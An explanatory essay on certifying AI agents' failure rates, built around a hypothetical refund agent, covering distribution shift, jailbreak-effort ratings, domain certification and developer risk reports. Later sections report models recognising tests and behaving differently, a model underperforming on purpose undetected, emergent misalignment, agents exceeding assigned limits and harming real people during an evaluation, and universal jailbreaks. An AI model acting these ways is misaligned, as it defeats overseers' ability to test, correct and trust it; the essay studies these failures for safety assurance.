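Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift, using x for an input and y for the correct answer to it:

- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(x), while the correct answer to each input stays the same. The rise in gift-card orders is an example.
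- Label shift is a change in the mix of correct answers, P(y), while the inputs that call for each answer look the same as before. If a popular post encourages people to ask for refunds after the deadline, the agent should refuse more often, although each late request reads much like earlier ones.
- Conditional shift is a change in which answer is correct for a given input, P(y | x). Suppose the policy allows refunds for lost parcels, and a courier starts using the status "not delivered" for parcels waiting at a depot as well as for lost ones. The same message and the same order record may now call for a refusal.

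Real changes often combine these shifts. The retailer's specification rules out one common cause of conditional shift, because E includes a fixed refund policy. It doesn't rule out the courier's change, and an auditor who relies on the same order record could miss the resulting failures.

The retailer can correct for the gift-card shift because it records how customers pay. It can measure the failure rate for each payment method, then recalculate the overall rate whenever the shares change. It could also add a traffic limit to E. Capping gift-card orders at 4 percent of the agent's conversations, with software sending any excess to staff, would keep the overall rate at about 9 in 10,000.

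Both remedies need a reliable failure rate for gift-card orders alone. A test of 10,000 conversations includes about 100 such orders, with perhaps two failures. The upper 95 percent confidence limit on their failure rate would then be about 6 percent, three times the true rate. If gift-card orders rose to 10 percent of conversations, the retailer could claim only that the overall failure rate was no higher than about 63 in 10,000.

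Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many labelled answers are needed to certify a system as the number of groups grows. Their target is that at least 90 percent of the answers the system gives in every group are correct. If its true error rate is 5 percent, certifying one group with an 80 percent chance of success takes 179 labelled answers. With 50 groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. The number per group rises because all 50 claims must hold, and the more claims there are, the more likely it is that at least one is false by chance. If the true error rate is 9 percent, closer to the 10 percent limit, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 labelled answers.

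### What reweighting can restore

Priye and colleagues also tested repairs after a shift. They studied a gate that releases a model's answer only when a confidence score is high enough. Its performance has two measures, precision (the share of released answers that are correct) and coverage (the share of requests that get an answer). The gate can usually raise its precision by releasing fewer answers.

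The shift experiment used CLINC, a dataset of short requests that a program has to sort by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the categories. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25 percent of the evaluation pool but 18.18 percent of the dataset's official test set, so the mix of requests can differ considerably even within one published dataset.

When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30 percent, the precision of a gate calibrated on the old mix fell to 75.3 percent. This was label shift, because "none of these" became the correct answer more often while the requests looked the same.

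Reweighting makes the old labelled cases resemble the new mix. Each case receives a weight equal to the new share of its correct answer divided by the old share:

> w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

If the out-of-scope share rises from 6.25 to 30 percent, each out-of-scope case gets a weight of 4.8 and every other case about 0.75. The researchers' exact version achieves the same effect by discarding cases at random until the proportions are right. With these shares, it would keep every out-of-scope case but only about one in six of the others. About a fifth of the original sample would remain, leaving much less evidence for setting the gate's threshold.

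The results for the repairs were:

| Change | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the exact new shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional shift, 5% severity | New labels from the changed traffic | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional shift, 10% severity | New labels from the changed traffic | None certified | 0% |

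Exact reweighting restored the precision but left more than half of the requests unanswered. With estimated weights, the system answered more requests but missed the 90 percent target. A company would usually have to estimate the new shares, because its new traffic comes without correct answers.

For the conditional shift, the researchers turned a fraction of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting by inputs cannot help with this because it compares how common each input is now with how common it was before, and that ratio is 1 for every input. Detecting the shift requires new correct answers to check the model's answers against.

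New labels repaired the damage at 5 percent severity by roughly halving coverage. At 10 percent, the gate could not certify any answers. This is unsurprising, because if even the most confident answers are wrong one time in ten, no confidence threshold can raise precision usefully above 90 percent.

Checking a sample of live answers is also slow. The researchers' monitor labelled 5 percent of traffic, and within 2,000 probes it detected a conditional shift of 2.5 percent severity only 11.3 percent of the time. If the retailer audits 50 live conversations a day after the failure rate has risen to 21 in 10,000, it will find its first forbidden refund after nine or ten days on average. By then the agent will have issued about 200. One failure would also be weak evidence that the rate had risen, since the same audit would find one about every 67 days at the old rate.

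### Variables that nobody recorded

Reweighting by payment method is reliable only if January's gift-card conversations resemble those in the test, and they may not. The new customers might be younger, write shorter messages, or be more likely to have received the item as a present. If the agent fails in 1 of every 20 of their conversations instead of 1 in 50, the overall rate is 51 in 10,000, more than twice the corrected figure of 21.

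*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways a relevant variable can be missing. It may be outside the text, such as a fact about the writer, or it may be in the text but missing from the model's numerical representation, so that a human reader could notice a difference that the representation lacks. Standard adjustments correct only for differences that the representation captures.

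Their remedy is a worst-case estimate of the model's error on the new cases:

> worst case = adjusted estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The last two terms come from the data. σ measures how poorly the recorded variables predict the model's errors, and ν measures how unevenly the adjustment has to weight the old cases. The other three describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much they would improve the prediction of errors, C_D is how much they would help explain how the new cases differ from the old, and ρ is how closely those two effects are related. The analyst has to assume values for these three because they can't be calculated from the recorded variables alone.

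The researchers tried this with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and two altered versions of them. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning each problem requires. In both cases the standard adjustment made the model look better than it was, and the gap was larger when the reasoning had changed. A large enough allowance for omitted variables closed the gap, but the researchers knew how large it had to be only because they had the correct answers to the altered problems.

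Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the allowance by hiding some recorded variables and measuring how much the estimate changes. The retailer could do this with order value or product type. This would be a sensible precaution, but it measures only the effect of variables the retailer knows about, and the missing ones may have a stronger effect. The right allowance also varies a lot between uses. When the researchers used the worst-case estimate to train models, the best value of the product ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech.

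### The same model with different settings

A shift can also come from the system running the model. The company hosting a model may change its sampling temperature or its quantization, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Neither change retrains the model, and a check that only compares version numbers would miss both.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how differences between test and deployment conditions affect a conformal method. The method returns a set of possible answers, using an inclusion threshold chosen so that the set contains the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time. They tested eight small language models under 12 combinations of three quantization modes and four temperatures.

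Changing the temperature can make the method fail on a question it handled before. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at temperature 1, and the threshold for including an answer is 20 percent, so both are included. At temperature 0.5, the same model gives them about 84 and 16 percent, and only the first is included. The method then fails if the second answer is the correct one.

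The next table gives the average share of sets that contained the correct answer. In use, the models always ran at temperature 0.5 with four-bit quantization. The researchers set the threshold under those settings and, separately, under each of the 11 other combinations.

| Dataset | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
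| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the worst mismatch reduced the share of sets containing the correct answer from the promised 90 percent to about 51 percent, with the same questions and the same trained model. On a fourth dataset, of commands for mobile phones, the average effect was only a few percentage points. The researchers found no simple ordering of the settings that predicts how much damage a change does. With some mismatches, the sets contained the correct answer more often than promised.

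One repair is to calculate a threshold under every combination of settings and use the most cautious one. This restored the target in nearly all cases but made the lists of possible answers longer. The repair covers only settings tested in advance, and Doula and Mühlhäuser studied small models choosing from fixed lists of answers. The retailer would have the same kind of problem with the doubt score that decides which refunds go to staff. If a new temperature makes the agent look more certain, fewer doubtful refunds will reach staff.

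### A new or retrained model

Replacing the model is a larger change. Bensalem and colleagues note that their three-layer scheme could keep its structure after an update, but that someone would have to measure every layer's failure rate again from new runs. The retailer could likewise keep its definitions of E and F, its spending cap and its test procedure, but it would have to measure the failure rate again. This holds even if the new model scores better on every public benchmark, because a model can improve on average and get worse on gift-card orders.

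Retraining a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The experiment doesn't show that training on ordinary refund transcripts, which are quite different from sabotaged code, would have the same effect. But if the retailer retrains its agent to handle gift cards better, it has to repeat the whole test, not just the gift-card conversations.

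### Noticing a shift without labels

A company can look for changes in a model's inputs or scores while it waits for audits. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using a standard measure of the largest gap between two distributions:

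> D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90 percent of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60 percent of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on unshifted data.

In 800 trials with five kinds of shift, the monitor gave a valid alarm 86.8 percent of the time. The other trials all failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The test was easy, however, because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. It also measured only whether the scores changed, not whether the classifier had become less accurate.

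Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor reached 80 percent detection only when at least 20 percent of the traffic came from the new source. A test called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4 percent share after about 930 prompts. But when Leong tried CUSUM on harmless traffic from several sources, its false-alarm rate hardly changed in one run and rose to 100 percent in another. On similar mixed traffic, the original monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6 percent.

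The gift-card share rose by only nine percentage points, so a monitor of this kind might well miss the change. The retailer would do better to count gift-card orders, which would go from about 100 a day to 1,000. A general monitor is mainly useful for catching changes that the retailer didn't think to check for.

Leong tried to follow each alarm with an automatic repair that reweighted the old labelled cases, but for three of the four classifiers the repair silently did nothing. The method trains a small program to tell old inputs from new ones, then gives more weight to old inputs that look new. For these three classifiers, the program separated the two groups perfectly, so no old input looked new and all of them received the same minimum weight. The effective sample size, a common check on reweighting, was therefore at its maximum of 300 out of 300. This normally suggests healthy weights,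 but here it meant that no reweighting had taken place.

Reducing the inputs to 32 dimensions before comparing them helped two of these classifiers on one type of shift. For Llama Guard, the method's answer set contained the correct label in 88.5 percent of cases, up from 55.5 percent and close to the 90 percent target. The old labelled cases in this experiment were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so it's unclear how well this would work on an ordinary change in traffic.

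### When the system runs out of confident answers

Sometimes a shift is obvious without labels. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studied agents that classify network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. For each of six open models, a threshold was set on one dataset and the model was tested on another, then the datasets were swapped. In all 12 cases, not one of 2,000 answer sets contained the correct label.

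In two of the cases, the model's top choice was still correct more than 77 percent of the time. But the thresholds were set on familiar traffic, where the models were almost certain, and on unfamiliar traffic they never gave the correct answer a high enough probability to include it. One model's threshold was 98.8 percent, and the highest probability it gave any correct answer was 86.6 percent.

As a result, between 96 and 100 percent of the answer sets were empty, compared with only about 4 percent on familiar traffic. Anyone running the system would notice this almost immediately. If an empty set sends the case to a person, the agent takes hardly any actions on its own, which is costly for the company but not dangerous.

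This is good evidence that an operating envelope can include a safe response to a change nobody predicted. That response works only if the change makes the model less confident. In the worst of the 12 cases, about 4 percent of the sets were not empty, and all of those were wrong. A conditional shift might produce no empty sets, because the inputs are familiar and the model gives its usual confident answers.

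### Thresholds that keep adjusting

Li recommends either recalibrating on data from the new environment or using a method that adapts as conditions change. One such method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It changes the allowed error level α after every labelled case:

> α_next = α_now + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the last answer set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each adjustment. α falls after a miss, which makes the system more cautious, and rises slightly after a success. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target even if the cases change in ways nobody can model, including conditional shift.

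The method needs the correct answer soon after each case. A program that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand can easily get it, but the retailer learns the correct answer only for the conversations it audits. At 50 audits a day, the threshold would first become more cautious only after nine or ten days. The guarantee is also an average over time, so a system can meet it by failing often in January and refusing nearly everything in February, which does little to help anyone affected by the January failures.

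### Guarantees that weaken gradually

Bensalem and colleagues want their guarantees to weaken in proportion to how far conditions depart from those certified. A system could then degrade in a controlled way until someone certifies it again, but this requires a way to measure distance between meanings, which nobody has yet.

For a shift between recorded kinds of conversation, a simple version is already possible:

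> new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + K × d

Here d is the share of traffic that has moved from one kind to another, and K is the largest difference between the failure rates of any two kinds. In the gift-card example, d is 0.09. If the retailer knows nothing about the separate rates, it has to assume K could be 1, which gives a correct but useless limit of about 9 percent. If it knows the rates are 1 in 50 and 1 in 10,000, K is 0.0199 and the limit is 21 in 10,000, the same as the rate calculated at the start.

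A useful guarantee therefore depends mostly on the failure rate in the worst kind of conversation. Halving the failure rate on gift-card orders would roughly halve both K and the harm that any change in their share can do. The formula assumes that the failure rate within each kind of conversation stays the same, so it doesn't cover omitted variables or a conditional shift.

### Which changes end a rating

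The argument from distribution shift holds against a rating that gives only a list of permitted inputs and an average failure rate. If the model fails much more often on some permitted inputs than on others, an ordinary change in traffic can push the average above the rated figure. Extra margin, which protected most of the transfers in the CARE study, delays this by an unknown amount.

The argument does not apply to limits that hold in every case. The $200 cap on refunds works for any mix of customers, and in this respect resembles the transistor's limit. A claimed failure rate can also hold when the mix changes if even the worst kind of conversation fails no more often than claimed, or if the retailer records the kinds that matter and limits their shares. Neither approach protects the rate against a conditional shift, for which the retailer needs new labels. Changes chosen by an attacker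 are even harder to handle, because attackers look for the worst cases.

For the refund agent, these rules would be reasonable:

| Change | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Void until the retailer repeats the full test |
| New instructions, tools or refund policy | Void until the retailer repeats the full test |
| New temperature or quantization | Void, unless the retailer has already tested that setting |
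| New meaning for a field in the order record | Void for the refunds that depend on it, which go to staff until new audits are complete |
| Change in the share of a recorded kind of conversation | Valid if the recalculated upper limit is still within the claim |
| Alarm with no known cause | Suspended until the retailer audits a new sample |

The first two rules may take a lot of work to follow. A test of 10,000 conversations takes 833 hours of auditing, about a month's work for five people. If the model's developer released a new version every month and withdrew the old one, those five people would have to audit full-time, and each rating would expire at about the time they finished it. The retailer would benefit more from a developer's promise to keep one version available and unchanged for a year than from a small improvement in the model.

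## Attackers and models that recognise tests

Unlike customers who pay with gift cards, a fraudster is trying to make the refund agent fail, and may keep rewording a request until one version works. The fraudster's requests then differ from the test cases on purpose, so an audit of ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how the agent will handle them.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

The retailer's rating is an average-case claim. It limits the failure rate over the mix of conversations that customers actually have:

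> average over x of P(F | x) ≤ p

Here x is everything the customer writes in a conversation. A worst-case claim applies the limit to every permitted conversation separately:

> for every x in E, P(F | x) ≤ p

Two agents can both meet an average-case claim of 1 failure in 1,000 conversations yet give the retailer very different protection against fraud. If one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any conversation, a fraudster needs about 1,000 attempts for each forbidden refund. Suppose the other agent always fails when a customer uses one unusual wording, which comes up by chance in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and never fails otherwise. A fraudster who discovers that wording can use it on every order. If fraudsters use it in 0.5 percent of conversations, they add 50 failures per 10,000 conversations, five times the claimed limit.

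The line on a transistor's chart is a worst-case claim. Nobody can establish a worst-case claim for text by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word messages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its frontier models, includes results of both kinds. One test measures how well a model ignores malicious instructions planted in outside content. The share of attacks that failed, which is an average, rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 18 attempts at the first rate and 330 at the second.

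OpenAI uses a stricter measure for attackers that adapt to the model's answers. It gives the attacker n attempts, counts a success for the model only if all n fail, and plots the result against n. This comes closer to measuring the worst case, but it covers only the automated attackers OpenAI used.

### Attacker effort as a rating

A developer could also state how much work it takes to cause a failure. Burglary-resistant safes carry ratings of this kind, based on how many minutes they withstand testers with specified tools. For a model, the claim might be:

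> An attacker with skill s and access a needs at least h hours to cause failure F.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures in hours the effort needed to get past a system's safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, methods that work for a wide range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one in every system they tested, but finding them had come to take more work. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one in a leading system and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

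Results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. SC Media reported that a public bounty programme for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two methods worked on specific, simpler tasks.

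These figures are of limited use for a rating, which needs a lower limit on the effort an attack requires. One team's success after seven hours gives only an upper limit. Failed attempts support a lower limit, but only for attackers no better than the people who tried. A thousand hours of testing by many part-time testers may also reveal less than a week of testing by one specialist.

Also, once someone publishes an attack method, other attackers need little skill or time to use it. AISI's 10-minute result, for example, came from a vulnerability that was already public. An effort rating can therefore become invalid as soon as a method is published, even if the model hasn't changed, and it stays invalid until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

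Resistance to attack also varies by topic. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single figure for that model would mislead anyone who relied on it for the less protected topics. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation), so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be more resistant.

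Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that separates the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using it. It scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

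The first score depends on what other tools exist. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds a famous software flaw. This finding is serious in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw, but the same finding scores zero today because every security scanner can.

People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only public information. An effort rating needs a definition of F as precise as the one for forbidden refunds, and preferably a judge other than the developer.

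If a skilled person takes 40 hours at $100 an hour to find a wording that gets fraudulent refunds from the refund agent, the search costs $4,000. A fraudster recovers that with 20 refunds at the $200 cap. The retailer could hire testers to estimate how long the search takes, then limit how many refunds one customer or address can receive before a staff member reviews them.

### Domain certification

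Testing is not the only way to support a worst-case claim. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a limit on how likely a system is to give a particular off-topic answer, whatever the user writes. Their algorithm, called VALID, uses two models. L is a large general model, and G is a small "guide" trained from scratch only on text from the permitted domain, such as medical questions and answers. For each prompt x, VALID works as follows:

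1. L proposes an answer y. The software records L(y|x), the probability that L gave to that answer.
2. The software computes G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same answer without seeing the prompt.
3. It releases the answer if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k × N, where N is the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and k is a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and asks L for another, up to T times. If no answer passes, the system declines the request.

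Suppose k is 5, so L's probability may be up to 2⁵, or 32, times the guide's per token. L proposes a 20-token on-topic answer and gives each token a probability of 0.5, while the guide gives each one 0.1. The factor is 5 per token, so the answer passes. For an off-topic answer of the same length, L again gives each token 0.5, but the guide gives each one only 0.001. The factor is 500 per token, so the software rejects the answer.

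The guarantee for the combined system M is

> M(y|x) ≤ 2^(k × N) × T × G(y)

The software releases y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance that L proposes y and the software releases it on any one try can't exceed that amount. Over T tries, the chance is at most T times that limit. The guide isn't given the prompt, so the limit is the same for every prompt, including unforeseen ones.

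For the off-topic answer above, with T = 1, the limit is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. An attacker who finds a prompt that makes L more likely to give this answer also raises the ratio. Once the ratio passes the threshold, the software rejects the answer every time. For the on-topic answer, the formula gives a number above 1, so it imposes no restriction.

Emde and colleagues tried VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic answers, 95 percent of the off-topic test answers had a limit below 1 in 10 billion in all three domains. The medical system used Llama-3-8B as L and a guide about one fortieth its size. On PubMedQA, a medical test, they counted a question only if L got it right and VALID would release the correct written answer:

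| Limit that holds for every off-topic test answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

A moderate guarantee cost this system about 7 percentage points, and a strong one cost more than a third of its correct answers.

The guarantee limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately, which is much weaker than limiting the probability that the model goes off topic at all. If an off-topic answer could have any of 32 words at each of its 20 positions, there would be about 10³⁰ such answers. Even if each had a probability limit of 10⁻³⁰, the limits would add up to more than 1 and rule nothing out. Emde and colleagues call the full sum intractable and instead certify the worst answer in a finite set of examples.

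The VALID paper gives the example of a system that handles 10 requests a second, whose operator can tolerate one answer a year from a set of off-topic answers. It recommends limiting the probability of each answer to about 1 in a billion. That meets the operator's target if the set contains only one answer, which would appear at most about once every three years. If the set contained 1,000 answers, the guarantee would allow about 315 a year. The true number could be far lower, since VALID also filters well in practice. At its best setting on the medical data, it rejected 99 percent of off-topic answers and 1 percent of on-topic ones.

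The proof works because the guide has no access to the prompt, but this also causes errors. A tax chatbot might answer "once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, and VALID could let that through because it is a sensible answer to a question about how often to file a tax report.

Harm within the domain is a larger gap. Emde and colleagues say that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model from discussing other subjects but probably can't, on its own, make it behave well. "I have refunded $150 to your card" is on topic whether or not the policy allows the refund, so VALID doesn't improve the retailer's rating. It could help keep the agent from giving medical advice if the company hosting the model reveals the probability of each answer, which VALID needs for its comparison.

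### Recognising an evaluation

An attacker changes the cases that a system receives. Unlike a transistor, software can also sometimes detect that it is being tested and respond differently than it would to the same kind of case in ordinary use.

Korzekwa recounts an early example from a simulation of evolution. A researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so the program tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then rose again. Without needing to understand what a test was, the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they encountered the test's inputs, which never changed.

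Language models can recognise tests from their content. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often understood their exact purpose. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

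The result, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Google's scores, for instance, rose from 0.76 to 0.87. In a 2025 study with different transcripts, the best of nine models had reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks for agents.

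Many of the test transcripts were short exam questions, which are easy to spot, so these figures don't show that a model would recognise a realistic simulation. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, on the untested assumption that the model answers honestly.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which altering a model's internal signals for being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. They also cite Anthropic, which reported that mentions of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5's output rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so such counts are a lower limit on recognition.

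A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is grading it, or worse because a simulated action harms nobody. It might also underperform on a test of dangerous skills, and GPT-6 Astra could do this without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as one limitation of its alignment results for that model, and accepts that finding no failures in testing doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

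### Tests that a model cannot distinguish from use

If a model behaves differently in tests, the test cases and later cases are no longer exchangeable, even if their mix of customers and products is identical. Suppose a model recognises a share s of the test conversations and never fails in those. The test then measures

> measured rate = (1 − s) × true rate

An agent that issues 10 forbidden refunds per 10,000 real conversations should pass the retailer's 10,000-conversation test only 3 percent of the time. If it recognises 80 percent of the simulated conversations and issues no forbidden refunds in those, the test measures a rate of 2 per 10,000, and the agent passes 95 percent of the time. If it recognises all of them, even a longer test won't detect the problem. A guard band can't cover this error because nobody knows what share of the test conversations the agent recognises, and the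 agent might behave worse in tests than in real use.

Test recognition matters most for behaviour that a model can produce or withhold, such as skipping a tedious check or helping with a harmful request. It matters less for errors of understanding, because an agent that misreads a clause of the refund policy will probably misread it in a test too.

Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, because real users wrote the messages. Some clues remain in the earlier model's replies. After Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of real conversations with new ones, the identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in scores. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

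OpenAI has extended simulation to agents. On more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But past tasks can't show how an agent would behave in situations that have never come up, including many of the most dangerous ones.

Auditing live conversations avoids the problem more completely. If the retailer picks the conversations at random after they end, the agent has no way to behave differently in the audited ones. Random selection makes the audited and unaudited conversations from that period exchangeable.

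The retailer could do this before it trusts a new agent with money. For the first 3,000 live conversations, the payment software could accept each refund request but hold the payment until an auditor has checked it. The customers would be real, and the only drawback beyond the usual 250 hours of auditing would be slower refunds. The method works because someone can cancel a held payment, so it doesn't help when the harm is immediate, such as when a model gives dangerous instructions to a real user.

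### Agents that change their own conditions

An agent that can run code may be able to change the permissions, settings or monitoring that define its operating envelope, whereas a transistor can't raise its own supply voltage or remove its heat sink. OpenAI's agents exceeded their assigned limits several times in 2026, as METR described in August and ABC News in October.

This possibility is part of why Korzekwa thinks product safety rules come too late for AI. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on public roads, so the manufacturer can build and test the car, then release it or send it back. An AI system that can gain influence nobody gave it could do so during the test.

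A case of this kind has since occurred at AISI. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), its testers gave agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

Korzekwa's argument is strong against a rating that depends on the model staying within its limits voluntarily. It is weaker against a rating of the limits themselves. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months after reporting the incident. Engineers can inspect and attack such controls without first predicting what the model will do, and can then make a claim of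 this form:

> Whatever the model outputs, the controls allow a forbidden action with probability at most q.

For the refund agent, the forbidden action might be paying more than $200 on one order. The payment software prevents this as long as the agent can't change anything the software relies on. If the retailer later lets the agent edit order notes, and the software reads earlier refunds from those notes, the agent could delete a record and pay the same customer twice. The retailer should therefore check whether any of the agent's tools can alter the information that each limit in E depends on.

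The controls are also software, and frontier models have become good at breaking software. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A rating for the controls is therefore another effort rating, with the model as the possible attacker, and it needs new tests whenever the same controls are used on a more capable model. The refund agent's two tools accept only a few fixed fields, so it has much less to attack than a coding agent with command-line access.

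## Judging a developer's published safety claim

The retailer can measure its own agent, but it can't repeat most of the tests a developer runs on the model inside it. For dangers that begin with the model, such as a model that works against its own developer, a customer has to rely on what the developer publishes. An engineer would put these questions to a data sheet, and a customer can put them to a safety claim:

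1. What does the rating cover?
2. Under which conditions does it hold?
3. Which failure does it limit?
4. How often may that failure happen?
5. How confident is the developer?
6. How much room is there for error?
7. What makes the rating lapse?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, contains the best-documented claim to test them on. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as "low" as of 15 July.

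| Question | The refund agent | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One model version with fixed instructions | Anthropic's models, chiefly Mythos 5 and one called Model 2 |
| Conditions | Limits on users, inputs, length, tools and spending | Use inside Anthropic, under its monitoring and access controls, and use by customers |
| Failure | A refund that the policy forbids | Catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings |
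| Frequency | At most 1 in 1,000 conversations | "Low" |
| Confidence | 95 percent | Words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" |
| Room for error | A pass mark of 4 failures in 10,000 instead of 10 | Four listed ways in which the assessment could be too optimistic |
| Lapse | A new model, new instructions, new tools or a new policy | A new report, expected every three to six months |

The rating covers Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Including it is sensible because a misaligned model could do damage while working for its own developer.

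The failure being rated is harder to define. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had a chapter about "sabotage", while the matching chapter in August is about "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low", and part of that change could come from the new definition. It accepted in August that the evidence could still support "very low". The two grades evidently overlap, and a customer can't tell how much worse "low" is.

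The conditions also need checking, because a rating that relies on a safeguard holds only while the safeguard is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse of this kind, which was revealed in the August report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses another disclosed lapse, in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored. Neither lapse proves that the misalignment rating is wrong. But the retailer's payment software enforces the refund cap on every payment, whereas a reader of the risk report has to trust that Anthropic's safeguards were running wherever the argument depends on them.

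### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims. They distinguish known misalignment from misalignment the company may have missed, and "pervasive" misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. The most worrying kind is unknown, severe and pervasive. Anthropic considers this kind very unlikely, and thinks its controls are somewhat likely to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it.

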